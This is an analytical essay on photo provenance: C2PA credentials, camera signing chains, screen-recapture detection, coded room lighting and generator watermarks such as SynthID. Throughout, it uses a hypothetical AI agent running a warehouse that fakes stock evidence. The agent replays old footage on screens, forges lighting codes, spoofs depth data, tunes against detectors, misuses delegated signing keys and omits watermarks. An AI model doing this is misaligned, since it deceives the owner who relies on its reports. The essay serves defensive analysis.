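Lynch and Hanna describe how Google checks the phone's software and keys, but no comparable check on the sensor. They say that Google is working with C2PA on future assurance levels that reach deeper into the hardware. Jang proposes to protect this part of the path with four measures:

- The sensor and the processor authenticate each other when the camera starts, so that the processor rejects an adapter or an unknown sensor.
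- The sensor encrypts the picture data, so that nobody can read them from the link.
- It attaches a tag to the data, computed from the data and a secret key. The processor computes the tag again and rejects the data if the two differ.
- Each frame includes a number that never repeats, so that the processor also rejects old frames.

Encryption matters least for provenance, because a forger gains little from reading a picture that the camera is about to sign. The frame numbers would help the warehouse owner by preventing anyone from feeding Tuesday's frames into the camera on Thursday to get a new signature. They would not stop the AI system from taking Tuesday's finished file out of the archive.

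In Jang's design, the data then go to a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the operating system cannot read or change. Software there decrypts the data, produces the JPEG, writes the manifest and signs it. Ordinary apps receive only the signed file, so a malicious app cannot replace the picture before it is signed. The manifest would also record that the camera had authenticated its sensor.

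Jang measured the cost of part of this design on a prototype built from a small Sony sensor, a programmable chip and a Raspberry Pi computer. Computing the tag for one frame of 1920 × 1232 pixels took about ten million clock cycles, or roughly four per pixel. For video at 30 frames a second, that comes to

10,000,000 × 30 = 300,000,000 cycles per second,

so the chip would have to run at 300 MHz or more, which was beyond the practical limit of Jang's module. Still photographs are less demanding. At 100 MHz, the same module could process ten such frames a second, and a single 48-megapixel picture would take about two seconds if the cost grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

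The measurement is evidence against this particular way of computing tags, and Jang concludes that the design needs dedicated cryptographic circuits, which many phone processors already have. Truepic, a company that sells image verification, has built a similar system on Qualcomm's phone chips, and the industry body behind the CSI-2 link has published a security framework for cameras in cars. That framework protects data only as far as the processor, whereas Jang wants a signed file that anyone can check later.

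Jang's promise of an "unbreakable" link to reality goes well beyond the evidence. The prototype tested the tag, but the complete system is still a five-stage plan. The design also moves more software into the protected part of the processor, where a mistake like Nikon's would do just as much damage. Apple's Reference Image mode goes further by having the sensor itself sign, but its users have to trust Apple's servers instead of the phone's image software.

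### AI processing before the signature

The camera's own software can still change a picture before signing it, even when the path from sensor to signature is perfectly protected. All digital cameras compute part of what they show. In most sensors, each cell measures only red, green or blue, and the processor estimates the other two colours from neighbouring cells. Phones also combine several exposures into one clear picture at night. In both cases, the result is computed from light that reached the sensor.

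Generative enhancement adds detail that the sensor didn't record. If a camera with a 48-megapixel sensor zooms in 20 times further than its lens allows, it uses only 1/400 of the sensor's area, or 120,000 pixels. To deliver a 12-megapixel picture, the software has to produce 100 pixels for every one that the sensor measured. Conventional enlargement creates gradual transitions between the measured values, which makes the picture look blurred. A generative model produces a sharp-looking picture by adding detail typical of the pictures it was trained on.

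If the warehouse owner uses such a zoom to read the serial number on a distant crate, the picture may show a crisp 8 where the crate has a 3. If both digits would have produced the same measurements, the sensor has not recorded which one is on the crate, however clear the picture looks. The camera took the picture and its signature is valid, even though the model supplied the digit.

Content credentials can disclose this kind of processing. An actions assertion can include the source type of an image. C2PA takes most of its source-type terms from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media. These include separate terms for an ordinary digital capture, for several frames merged without generative AI, and for a captured picture with elements from a generative model. Lynch and Hanna say the Pixel's camera app attaches the appropriate description for each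 capture mode. A photograph that relies on a generative zoom should therefore have a different description from an ordinary snapshot.

Both photographs still have valid credentials, as Google intends. Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that when only synthetic pictures are labeled, people wrongly assume that all the others are free of AI. Google therefore prefers to distinguish between media with verifiable information about how they were made and media without it. This is reasonable, but it makes a simple "credentials valid" badge less informative, so the owner has to open the details to learn whether her camera generated part of the picture.

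The details may not be enough either, because a source type for the whole picture does not show which part the model filled in. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where edits were made and, when possible, thumbnails of the pictures that went into the result. This is easier for edits made after capture, because the camera's signed original can serve as a comparison. If the enhancement happens before the first signature, there may be no signed original. A camera could solve this by signing the unenhanced picture too, and Apple's reference picture does roughly this.

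The label also depends on how the camera maker classifies its own software. A neural network that removes noise may smooth away a real scratch or add texture to a blank wall, and its maker may not regard it as generative. A signature also doesn't guarantee that the label is present. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave AI-generated images a manifest that described them as edited in a photo editor and left out the source type. They did not have to break the cryptography, and according to the paper the standard permits the omission. They signed with their own test certificates, so the experiment does not show that a company on C2PA's trust list would sign such a manifest. Since version 2.3, C2PA has recommended, but not required, that manifests declare whether their list of actions is complete.

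## Genuine camera signatures on photographs of screens and staged scenes

The video adapters that Jang describes feed false data into a camera behind the lens. A forger can get a similar result without opening the camera by placing a false scene in front of it. C2PA's example is a photograph of a picture on a high-definition television. As with the screen in front of the SmartVault's camera, the signature is correct, but a viewer who doesn't know about the television thinks the photograph shows a real event. C2PA classes this as an attack on human assumptions rather than a technical one.

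Engineers call this gap the analog hole. Better keys, hashes and chips do not close it, because a camera measures how much light arrives, not what sent it. An outside time-stamp exposes an old file presented as new, but it does not expose old footage replayed on a screen. If the warehouse system plays Tuesday's footage in front of the camera on Thursday, the camera makes new frames, numbers them correctly and obtains a genuine time-stamp for Thursday. Microphones have the same weakness, because a loudspeaker can play a generated conversation to them.

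In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell photographs of screens from photographs of real scenes. They showed 43 students 16 photographs each, half of them real and half taken of large, high-quality televisions with the frame out of view. The students knew that some pictures showed screens, but were right 50.15% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers did not test the students on projections, prints or partial recaptures, in which a real person stands in front of a screen showing another place.

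A forger can also stage a real scene instead of photographing a display. A warehouse system that directs forklifts could have them stack empty crates in aisle 7, or move the same 500 full crates into whichever aisle the camera records next. The pictures would show real objects, but the owner would draw a false conclusion about her stock.

### Traces that a screen leaves in a photograph

A screen is a regular grid of tiny lights, and a camera sensor is a regular grid of cells. Two overlapping grids with slightly different spacing produce moiré, broad wavy bands that neither grid contains. If the screen's pixels fall on the sensor 1.05 cells apart, for example, a band appears every 21 cells. Screens leave other traces too. The glass reflects the room, brightness varies across the panel, colours are processed twice, and edges lose sharpness twice.

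In *Mitigating S-RAHA*, Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on such traces to stop people from photographing private pictures on a dating app and passing them on. They collected 1,500 originals and 1,500 recaptures and set aside 450 for testing, of which the network classified 98.89% correctly. The recaptures it missed, about two of 225, came from good OLED screens photographed almost head-on in a room about as bright as the screen.

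A careful forger would choose those conditions. The collection covered angles of 15° to 45°, so the score mostly reflects easier cases. The training and test pictures also came from the same collection, and Liu and colleagues warn that most such detectors need training on the particular display panel. They doubt that training could cover every screen on the market, let alone projectors and prints.

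False alarms matter more for a camera that runs all day. Sood and colleagues report that their network wrongly flagged 1.78% of originals, which would be about 26 false alarms a day at one check per minute. Fluorescent and LED lights, both common in warehouses, were among the causes. The more fundamental problem is that the evidence gets weaker as screens improve, because all these traces are side effects of imperfect displays.

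### Depth and focus

Depth is harder to imitate, because even a perfect screen is flat. A time-of-flight sensor, which newer iPhones have, emits light and measures how long it takes to return from each part of the scene. However, flatness alone is weak evidence of a screen, since walls and floors are flat too.

Liu and colleagues' system, Scoop, therefore makes a second depth map from the colour picture alone, using a neural network that estimates distances from visual cues. If the camera faces a television showing a row of shelves, the network estimates several metres of depth, while the depth sensor measures a flat surface. Scoop compares the two maps region by region and highlights where they disagree, leaving the viewer to judge whether the recapture is malicious.

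The researchers tested Scoop on 122 scenes, 78 of them recaptures from televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard figures. With an iPhone 14 Pro, it detected 94.81% of the recaptures. With a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, whose sensor handles reflections less well, it detected 74.03% and wrongly flagged 17.78% of the ordinary scenes. The paper gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02%. This should presumably be 2%, since one false alarm among the 44 ordinary scenes would be about 2%.

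Some forgeries defeat this comparison in principle:

- A life-size solid prop has the right depth, so the two maps agree.
- A document is flat in reality and flat on a screen. Scoop cannot detect a photograph of an altered contract, and the same would be true of a shipping label.
- Beyond about eight metres the phones' sensors measure nothing useful, although a screen large enough to fill the view at that distance is expensive.

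Sony sells a related check to news organisations, for both video and still pictures. It concedes that a signature alone cannot be used to distinguish a real subject from a picture on a monitor, so its cameras also record 3D depth information during capture. According to Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus*, this information comes from the autofocus system. Autofocus of this kind typically compares the views through opposite sides of the lens, which differ more for objects further from the plane of focus. The picture and depth data thus come from the same sensor, so a forger cannot simply point the depth sensor at something else. But the two views are at most a few centimetres apart, so precision presumably falls quickly with distance. Sony calls the check highly accurate but gives no error rate, and only subscribers to its validation site can run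 it.

### Motion, time and location

When a phone moves while filming a real scene, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, whereas the picture on a television shifts as one flat surface. Liu and colleagues suggest combining many frames with readings from the phone's motion sensors to make the depth map more accurate, but they have not measured how well this works. They also point out that a forger can move the camera and the display together to create an illusion of movement. This check would not work for a camera bolted to a warehouse wall, because the camera does not move.

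The recorded time and location can help when they contradict what the picture shows. For example, a signed photograph of a beach in Spain is suspicious if its GPS position is in Rotterdam. But GPS rarely works indoors, and cheap equipment can imitate its signals. In the warehouse, even perfect location data would not expose the forgery, because the photographed screen is in aisle 7, where the picture was supposed to be taken.

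### Coded room lighting

A different defence puts the secret in the room's lighting instead of the camera. In *Noise-Coded Illumination*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) make lamps flicker very slightly in a secret pattern that looks like ordinary noise. Any camera in the room records the pattern without special hardware.

Suppose a lamp has average brightness l, and its code c(t) varies around zero. A point in the scene that reflects a share r of the lamp's light to the camera has the recorded brightness

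y(t) = (l + c(t)) · r + noise.

As in the textbook watermark scheme, the analyst multiplies the recording by the secret pattern and averages the product, so that everything unrelated to the pattern nearly cancels. Dividing the result by the average of c(t)² leaves r. Repeating this for every pixel gives a "code image", which shows the scene as that lamp alone would light it. The method needs video, typically 450 frames (15 seconds at 30 frames a second), so it cannot check a single photograph.

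If someone pastes an object into the video afterwards, the object usually lacks the code and appears black in the code image. Cuts show up as jumps in the code's timing. In one staged interview, the timing showed that an editor had taken the answers from a sound check recorded before the questions. Michael and colleagues demonstrated the method in nine real scenes, including a public event where the audience of over 100 people did not notice the flicker. They mostly measured how clearly the code stands out from noise under various conditions, so they give no single detection rate to compare with Scoop's.

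The method was designed to detect edited video, but the same principle should work for many recaptures. A generated video shown on a screen would not contain the lamps' code, and footage replayed from Tuesday would contain Tuesday's code instead of the current one. Strong sunlight, constant motion, overexposed areas and deep shadow weaken the signal. Props are a more basic problem, because an empty crate reflects the coded light just as a full one does.

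Much depends on who knows the codes. Michael and colleagues argue that some protection remains even if they leak, since a forger then has to fake a consistent picture for each lamp and not just one picture. That is a real obstacle for someone inventing a new scene. It is a much smaller one for an AI system that wants to replay an old scene in a quiet warehouse. With the codes, the system could extract each lamp's code image from genuine footage before the crates leave, then add the images together again with Thursday's codes:

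y(t) = sum over all lamps of (l + c(t)) · r.

An ordinary screen could then show the result, since the researchers used computer and television screens as coded lamps. Hiding the codes from the system might not be enough if it can put a light sensor under each lamp and measure the flicker.

### Generator watermarks that survive the camera

If an AI generator made the picture on the screen, the picture's invisible watermark may survive in the signed photograph. The content credential then records a camera capture while the watermark points to a generative model. Both can be correct, because a real camera photographed a generated picture. The experiment in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* produced a similar conflict, but that one arose because the manifest was misleading.

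Researchers have designed several watermarks to survive being photographed on a screen, and most do well at close range. The results vary with the equipment. With the camera about 30 cm from the screen, *Sim-to-Real* (2025) found that StegaStamp, an academic watermark from 2020, had 4.6% of its hidden bits wrong. The figure was 1.13% in *NiMark* (2026) and about 0.15% in *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026). Other watermarks are more fragile. In the *NiMark* tests, SRWSS had 12.4% of its bits wrong when photographed head-on and 23% at an angle of 30°.

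If a watermark carries 100 bits and each has a 4.6% chance of error, all 100 are correct less than 1% of the time, so reading an exact serial number requires error correction. Recognising a message that the detector already expects is far easier, because about 95 of the 100 bits would match, compared with about 50, give or take 5, for a picture without the watermark.

*TIACam* (2026) reports 98% of bits correct for 100-bit messages across more than 300 photographs of screens. But like *NiMark*'s own method, it leaves the picture unchanged and uses features already in it, so it is closer to a fingerprint than a watermark and can identify only pictures that somebody registered beforehand.

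Most of these tests used distances of 20 to 40 cm. *Revelio* (2025) tested a 16-bit code hidden in video on a screen, which a phone could read from up to 2.5 metres away. Errors increased at 2.25 metres and beyond because the software had trouble finding the edges of the screen. A forger keeps those edges out of the picture, so decoders that rely on them may do worse on a real forgery than in the laboratory.

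The evidence on SynthID, the most widely used generator watermark, concerns digital copies. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes tests with 30 everyday transformations, such as cropping, compression and photo filters. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived repeated screenshots of a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital, and that the fact-checking site Snopes used it to expose the fake. A screenshot copies pixels directly, without a lens, so these results do not establish that SynthID survives a photograph of a television.

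A surviving generator watermark is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud, since an honest photograph of a hotel lobby may include a screen showing an AI-generated advertisement. Checking for watermarks also can't detect a replay of the owner's genuine footage, which contains no generator watermark.

### When the AI system controls the room

Most of these defences assume a forger who brings a screen to an untampered camera. An AI system that already runs the building can prepare more thoroughly. Sood and colleagues limit users to ten requests a minute to prevent automated probing of their detector, but that limit wouldn't apply to a system with its own copy of a detector. Such a system could adjust the screen's brightness, the room lights and the focus overnight, photograph the result thousands of times, and keep the settings that pass.

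A system that controls the depth sensor can do more damage. Liu and colleagues assume that the camera and its sensor are trustworthy. If the system can replace the depth data before the camera signs them, it can run a depth-estimation network on the false picture and submit the output as the sensor's reading. Scoop would then compare two nearly identical maps and detect no mismatch. The depth data therefore need the same protection on their way to the signing chip as the colour picture.

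Software can produce a thousand unsigned forgeries in an afternoon, but a signed recapture still requires physical work with a real camera and a suitable display or set of props. Liu and colleagues do not consider this prohibitive, since a television and a phone mount are enough. A fixed camera reduces the work further, because one well-placed screen can supply false footage for months. But somebody has to buy and install the screen, or a robot has to carry it into place, and a visitor to the building may then find it.

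A signature also narrows the search for the source of a fake. An unsigned fake could have come from any computer, but if a fake is signed with a key that belongs to a single camera, an investigator knows which camera to examine and can ask who had access to it. If it is an ordinary fixed camera, the warehouse owner can send someone to look for a screen in front of it. The Pixel uses each key only once, so its signatures don't narrow the search in this way.

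## What a signature proves when an AI agent can sign

An investigator who traces a false picture to a signing key still has to find out who or what used the key. This is fairly easy if only a photographer can press the shutter. But suppose the AI agent that decides when the warehouse cameras record can also ask a signing service to sign cropped pictures and stock reports, and the service returns a valid signature for everything the agent submits.

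Such a signature establishes that something applied the private key K to a claim containing particular hashes and assertions. Three further conclusions do not follow from it:

- **The assertions are true.** The software computes a signature for "aisle 7 is full" in exactly the same way as for "aisle 7 is empty".
- **A person approved them.** An agent can request a thousand signatures overnight without anyone looking at the files.
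- **The key's owner intended this use.** The owner may have given the agent access so that it could sign camera footage, and the agent may use that access to sign a picture it generated.

All three are reasonable guesses when someone signs a delivery note by hand, because that person had to pick up a pen and could read the note first. Whether they hold for an automatic signature depends on the system that requested it.

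### Holding a key and having permission to use it

C2PA distinguishes the signer, who holds the private key and is identified by the certificate, from the claim generator, which signs on the signer's behalf. Every content credential therefore already involves some delegation. An agent adds another step because it decides what to send the claim generator for signing.

The agent may have a copy of the key, or only permission to send requests to a service that holds it. The difference matters a lot to the key's owner, but a validator cannot detect it because validation uses only the public key, the signed message and the signature.

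An agent with a copy of the signing key can sign on any computer, and the owner may never learn of it. The owner can stop this only by having the certificate revoked. C2PA warns that revocation may also invalidate the manifests of other people who share the key, much as Nikon's revocation affected honest photographers.

An agent that only has permission to use the signing service must send it a request for each signature. The service can record or refuse each request and limit the number per hour. The owner can withdraw the permission at any time without revoking the certificate, but files the agent has already had signed remain valid.

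### How much a credential should change a belief

Bayes' rule offers a way to measure what a credential is worth as evidence. In its simplest form, it uses odds:

odds after seeing the credential = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the credential if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the credential is not evidence for or against the claim.

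Suppose the warehouse owner wants to know whether aisle 7 was full on Thursday, and receives a signed picture of full shelves with Thursday's time-stamp. The numbers here are invented. If the shelves were full, she would receive such a picture only 95% of the time, because the camera is sometimes offline. If they were empty, an outsider without access to the camera or the key would fake the picture successfully one time in a thousand. The picture is therefore 950 times as likely if the shelves were full (0.95/0.001). If she started with even odds, the odds are now 950 to 1 that they were full.

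Now suppose that the agent can obtain a signature either way. Let d be the probability that, if the shelves are empty, it submits a false picture of full ones, whether through deception, misuse or error. Such a picture also reaches her 95% of the time. The ratio becomes

0.95 / (0.95 · d + 0.001 · (1 − d))

| d | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the shelves were full, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
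| 0% | 950 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 90.8% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66.6% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, she would have received the same picture whatever was on the shelves, so it is worthless as evidence.

Unless d is very small, the ratio is close to 1/d, and the strength of the cryptography hardly matters. If a better security chip reduced the outsider's chance from one in a thousand to one in a million, the ratio at d = 10% would only rise from 9.9 to 10.0. More pictures from the same agent also add little. An agent that submits one false picture of aisle 7 will probably submit a second one to match, so two pictures with a ratio of 9.9 each would have a combined ratio of about 10, rather than the 98 they would have if they were independent.

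The credential gives no information about d, so the owner has to estimate it from what she knows about the agent and its operator. If d were as high as the fabrication rates that Kaynar and colleagues measured in agents given deliberately broken tools, 5.5% to 25.9%, the ratio would be between about 18 and 4. This is only an illustration, because those agents did not sign anything.

The same agent's signature can be much stronger evidence for a different claim. Suppose the agent has a reason to hide losses but none to invent them, and d is 50%. If the shelves are empty, the owner receives a signed picture of empty shelves about 47.5% of the time. If they are full, she might receive one 0.1% of the time, perhaps because the agent photographed the wrong aisle. The ratio is 475, so she should give a signed picture of empty shelves far more weight than one of full shelves. The signature also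 remains strong evidence that no outsider has altered the picture since the agent had it signed, because an outsider cannot get a signature for the altered version.

### Created and gathered assertions

A signer cannot vouch for everything in a manifest, so C2PA divides the assertions in a claim into two lists, "created" and "gathered". C2PA attributes only the created assertions to the signer. The gathered assertions come from other parts of the workflow, such as a person typing in a caption.

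For example, the agent might send a signing service a picture with the note "aisle 7, counted by J. Smit". The service adds a thumbnail it made itself. If the service works as intended, it puts the thumbnail on the created list and the note on the gathered list. A validator checks the hashes of both the same way. Nobody can change the note after signing without detection, but the signer has not vouched for the aisle, the count or the name.

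If a photograph's ordinary metadata contains a GPS position, C2PA does not hold the signer responsible for its accuracy, even if the hard binding covers it. If the signer copies the same coordinates into a metadata assertion on the created list, the signer is asserting that location, even though the coordinates may be no better protected against changes there.

Under version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, only the hard binding assertion has to be on the created list. The actions assertion, which records whether a camera captured the picture or a model generated it, may be on the gathered list. A manifest can therefore count as trusted even if its signer does not vouch for the picture's origin. C2PA asks the makers of viewing software to separate the two lists clearly, which a single "credentials valid" badge does not do.

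How much the lists help depends on the agent's role in signing. If it is an outside client of the signing service, its statements belong on the gathered list, and a careful reader can discount them. If it runs the claim generator, it decides which statements go on each list. C2PA describes created assertions as those the claim generator makes within its own trusted environment, and in this case the agent controls that environment.

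C2PA's list of threats also covers a client that tries to get its own assertions onto the created list. This is closely related to the misuse of claim generators, such as slipping an identity assertion into a camera's signing process. The client might send an assertion of a type that the claim generator normally writes itself, so that the software files it under "created" or a viewer displays it instead of the genuine one. C2PA recommends that signing services refuse unexpected types, check the number of assertions of each type, and never move gathered assertions to the created list.

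These rules filter statements by type, not by content. The note "aisle 7" has a permitted type even if the picture shows aisle 3. A service may also check values. A service with a record of each camera's location could catch this error, but it could not count the crates. C2PA presents value checks as a way to detect and limit abuse, and says they are not meant to make the public more confident in the data.

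### A generated picture signed as an edited one

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out, as in the experiment with misleading manifests in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. The researchers used Meta's Pixel Seal program to add an invisible 256-bit watermark to each of 500 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. They then signed two versions of each picture with the same key and certificate. One version's manifest named the image generator and gave a generative model as the source type. The other version's manifest recorded an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and gave no source type.

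When given two versions of a picture, the Content Authenticity Initiative's public verification site showed the first as AI-generated and the second as edited by a human, with no mention of AI. The site does not look for watermarks, so the manifest alone determined the result.

The site warned that it did not recognise the issuer of the researchers' self-signed certificates, and a validator that uses the official trust list would not mark either manifest as trusted. The warning would disappear if an agent could get a listed product's signing service to sign the misleading manifest.

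The paper understates the difference between the two manifests by describing it as the omission of a single field, which the standard permits. The second manifest also replaces "created" with "edited" and names a photo editor, although nobody had edited the pictures in the main test.

The standard is also stricter than the paper suggests. Version 2.2 of C2PA's specification requires the manifest of a newly generated picture to begin with a "created" action and a source type, although one of the specification's examples omits the source type. If the file began as an existing one, the manifest must begin with an "opened" action instead. The misleading manifest, as printed in the paper, has neither action.

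But a forger can easily get around this. An agent could save a generated picture without credentials, open it in an editor that supports the standard, and crop it. The new manifest would begin with "opened", which requires no source type, and then record the crop. Every statement in it would be true, but a reader would not learn that a model generated the picture.

The researchers' remedy is to check the manifest and the watermark together. Their program raises an alarm if a picture has an AI watermark and a valid manifest that does not disclose AI. They tested it on 3,500 files, made up of the 500 pictures in seven versions:

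- one with neither watermark nor manifest;
- one with only the watermark;
- one with the watermark and the honest manifest;
- one with the watermark and the misleading manifest;
- three with the misleading manifest, after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

The program classified every file correctly, but the test was fairly easy. The program counted a watermark as present if more than 75% of the 256 bits matched, which is eight standard deviations above chance. Even the worst watermarked picture matched on 90.2% of its bits, and nobody was trying to remove the watermark.

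The tests also left out files with a valid manifest and no watermark. The program's rules class these as "authenticated content", whether they are real photographs or generated pictures that never had a watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* acknowledges that a lost watermark is arguably more dangerous than a contradiction, because the joint check cannot detect the loss. The check is still useful against people who put a watermarked picture through an ordinary editor, but much less so against an agent that also controls the image generator and can leave the watermark out.

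### Identity assertions

The core standard identifies products, so newspapers and photographers who want their own names in a manifest need an extension. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines one. Suppose Alice, a photojournalist, has a digital credential from a professional body. Her software lists selected assertions, including the hard binding, with their hashes, and signs the list with her credential. The signed list goes into the manifest as another assertion, and the claim generator signs the whole manifest as usual. A reader can then check two signatures, one made with Alice's credential and one made by the camera or editing program.

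According to the specification, Alice's signature generally reflects her "authorization of or active participation in" the making of the file, although it looks much more like personal approval than a camera's signature does. The quoted wording covers both a photographer who took the picture herself and one who allowed an agent to take it.

The signer doesn't have to be the person named. The Creator Assertions Working Group assumes only a relationship of trust between the signer and that person, so an agent that controls someone's credential could sign in their name.

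The working group's example for journalists shows how little approval a signature may involve. Alice links her camera to a digital wallet containing her credentials, and from then on the camera records her identity in every picture. This is convenient and harmless while Alice holds the camera, but if an agent operates it, her name goes into pictures she has never seen.

### Who answers for a false statement

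A defender of content credentials might reply that signatures are useful even if they do not prove truth, because they make someone answerable for a lie. C2PA's security principles include non-repudiation, meaning that a signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. According to C2PA, the signature identifies the person, organisation, software or device that signed, but without an identity assertion it normally identifies only a product.

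Several parties could reject the blame for a false picture of the warehouse's aisle 7 without denying that the signature is genuine. The camera maker, whose product the certificate identifies, can point out that the camera signed the data it received. The logistics firm can blame the agent, and the agent's developer can blame the firm's configuration. If the manifest also names the owner, she can say she never saw the picture.

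The signature shows which key was used, but to settle these disputes an investigator would also need contracts, the agent's instructions and a record of who sent the request to the signing service. If the agent keeps that record, the record may be as unreliable as the picture.

If an agent and its user send requests to the same service, and the service signs both with the same key, nobody can tell from the signatures alone who made which request. A manifest can name the software that performed each action, but an agent that controls the claim generator can leave itself out. The source type does not solve this problem, although C2PA says that it clearly identifies actions performed by an AI system, because it mainly describes how the content was made. For example, a picture that an agent takes with an ordinary camera is still a digital capture.

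Giving the agent its own key helps distinguish its signatures from its owner's, provided the agent can't also use the owner's key. The owner's key could be kept on a device that signs only when the owner presses a button. Even then, a signature made with the agent's key doesn't prove that the agent chose to sign. A logistics firm could order its agent to sign a false picture and later blame a malfunction.

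With delegated signing, the reader learns that an agent signed a picture, on whose behalf, and within what limits. The owner signs a mandate in advance, such as "Key A may sign photographs from cameras 1 to 40 until 31 December". The agent signs each picture with key A and attaches the mandate. The checking software verifies both signatures and rejects a picture from camera 41.

The identity assertion provides some of what this requires. The Creator Assertions Working Group allows the named party to be software, so an agent could have its own identity. One identity assertion can also cover another, so an organisation can endorse a photographer's credential, for instance. The owner could endorse her agent's identity in the same way. But each endorsement applies to one file, so she would have to sign again for every picture. If she let software sign for her, the endorsement would no longer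 show that she had looked at the picture. A mandate is less misleading because it shows that she approved the agent without implying that she approved each picture.

A mandate and a traceable signature may both reduce d, though neither makes a picture true. If the threat of a contractual penalty lowered the chance of misuse by the logistics firm from 10% to 1%, the likelihood ratio in the earlier example would rise from about 10 to about 90, a larger gain than better cryptography would bring.

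Penalties can prevent a frozen camera from producing false pictures only by giving the firm a reason to maintain the camera. They influence a deceptive AI system only if the consequences of discovery affect its choices. Before any penalty applies, somebody must discover the false picture, for example by going to aisle 7 and finding the shelves empty.

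## How generator watermarks are omitted, removed and forged

Checking for a generator watermark seems a quicker way to discover a false picture than visiting aisle 7. If an AI model generated the picture of full shelves, a watermark detector may find the model's mark in the pixels. But the detector can also report a mark in a real photograph or find none in a generated picture. In a well-designed system, chance alone causes few false detections, but people and AI systems can cause both kinds of error deliberately.

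### Detection as a statistical test

Suppose a generator hides the same 256 secret bits in every picture. The detector reads 256 bits from a picture and reports a watermark if at least 192 of them, or 75%, match the secret ones. It can therefore still detect the watermark when compression or cropping has changed up to 64 bits.

An unmarked picture contains no message, but the detector still reads 256 bits from it. If these behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, about 128 of them will match. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, then limits the chance of a false alarm. For n bits and a threshold that lies t above one half, it gives

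P(false alarm) ≤ e^(−2nt²) = e^(−2 · 256 · 0.25²) = e^(−32),

or about 1 in 10^14. A service could check ten billion unmarked pictures and have only about one chance in 8,000 of raising a single false alarm.

*SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's account of its watermark, points out that the bits usually do not behave like the fair coin tosses the bound assumes. A neural network reads them, and a photo of a blank wall might push many of them the same way at once. If the 256 bits moved in 32 groups of eight identical bits, there would be only 32 independent tosses, and the bound would rise to e^(−4), or 1.8%.

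Google DeepMind therefore sets its threshold by measurement. It runs the detector on n pictures known to be unmarked and compares each new picture's score with theirs:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector reports a mark only if p is below the chosen false-alarm rate. A similar comparison with marked pictures lets it return no result in doubtful cases. This method needs no assumption about coins, but it cannot confirm very small rates. With 999 comparison pictures the smallest possible p is 1 in 1,000, and confirming a rate of 1 in 10^14 would take about 10^14 pictures. The new pictures also have to resemble the comparison set.

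### SynthID for pictures and text

Some watermarks are added while the image is being generated. Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, turn random noise into a picture in small steps. Two academic schemes hide a watermark in the starting noise. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings, which its detector looks for by running the process backwards, and Gaussian Shading hides a string of bits.

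SynthID instead adds its mark to the finished picture. Google DeepMind chose this design so that one encoder could serve all of Google's present and future models and one detector could check their output. The company also lists as an advantage that engineers can simply turn the watermark on or off. This is also a weakness for a principal who relies on the mark, because whoever runs the generator can skip the watermarking step.

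The detector determines separately whether a picture has a mark and what message the mark carries. The version of the watermark that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512 × 512 pixel picture, enough to identify the customer or model. A longer message makes the mark either easier to see or easier to destroy. Google can choose not to mark pictures in which the changes would show, such as nearly uniform ones.

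Google now lets users remove the visible watermark from AI content, but the invisible SynthID watermark stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, Engadget). A viewer without a detector then cannot tell from the watermark that the content is AI-generated.

Text offers less room for a hidden signal than images do. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that the eye ignores noise in a digital image, but a reader notices almost any change to a sentence. SynthID-Text therefore adds its watermark while the language model is choosing words. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. SynthID-Text draws several candidates using these probabilities and picks one through a knockout tournament, scoring them with a secret key and the preceding words. The text reads normally, but over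 many words the winners' scores are higher than expected by chance.

In a live trial described by the Columbia Journalism Review, feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses showed no difference in satisfaction between watermarked and unwatermarked text. Detection looks less secure. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that one detection score, a simple average over the rounds of the watermark's tournament, becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. They built an attack that exploits this without access to the model's internals.

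### Omission

An AI system that controls generation can omit the watermark instead of removing it later. It can switch off the watermark encoder or use an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that never had an encoder. If it can write software, it can also make images without an image model, for example by drawing a stock chart, rendering a warehouse in three dimensions, or copying crates from one genuine photograph into another.

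A watermark detector cannot identify AI-generated content that was never watermarked. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, explains that Google's detection tool detects only the watermark used by participating companies, not AI-generated content itself. According to TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?* (2026), Gemini could still recognise only the output of Google's own tools in June 2026, even though other companies had begun to use the watermark.

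The likelihood ratio shows how little a missing mark is worth. Suppose that 60% of false pictures come from generators that add a mark, and that the detector finds the mark in 90% of those. A false picture then shows no mark in

1 − 0.6 · 0.9 = 46%

of cases, while a real photograph almost never shows one. The missing mark is therefore 1/0.46, or 2.2, times as likely if the picture is real, which raises a probability of 50% to 68%. These numbers are invented, and they describe false pictures in general. If the picture comes from a system that chooses its generator in order to deceive, the share of marked pictures drops from 60% to nearly zero, and the ratio falls to 1.

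Checking for a watermark works better against error than against deliberate deception, because a system that illustrates a stock report with a generated picture by mistake has no reason to avoid the watermark.

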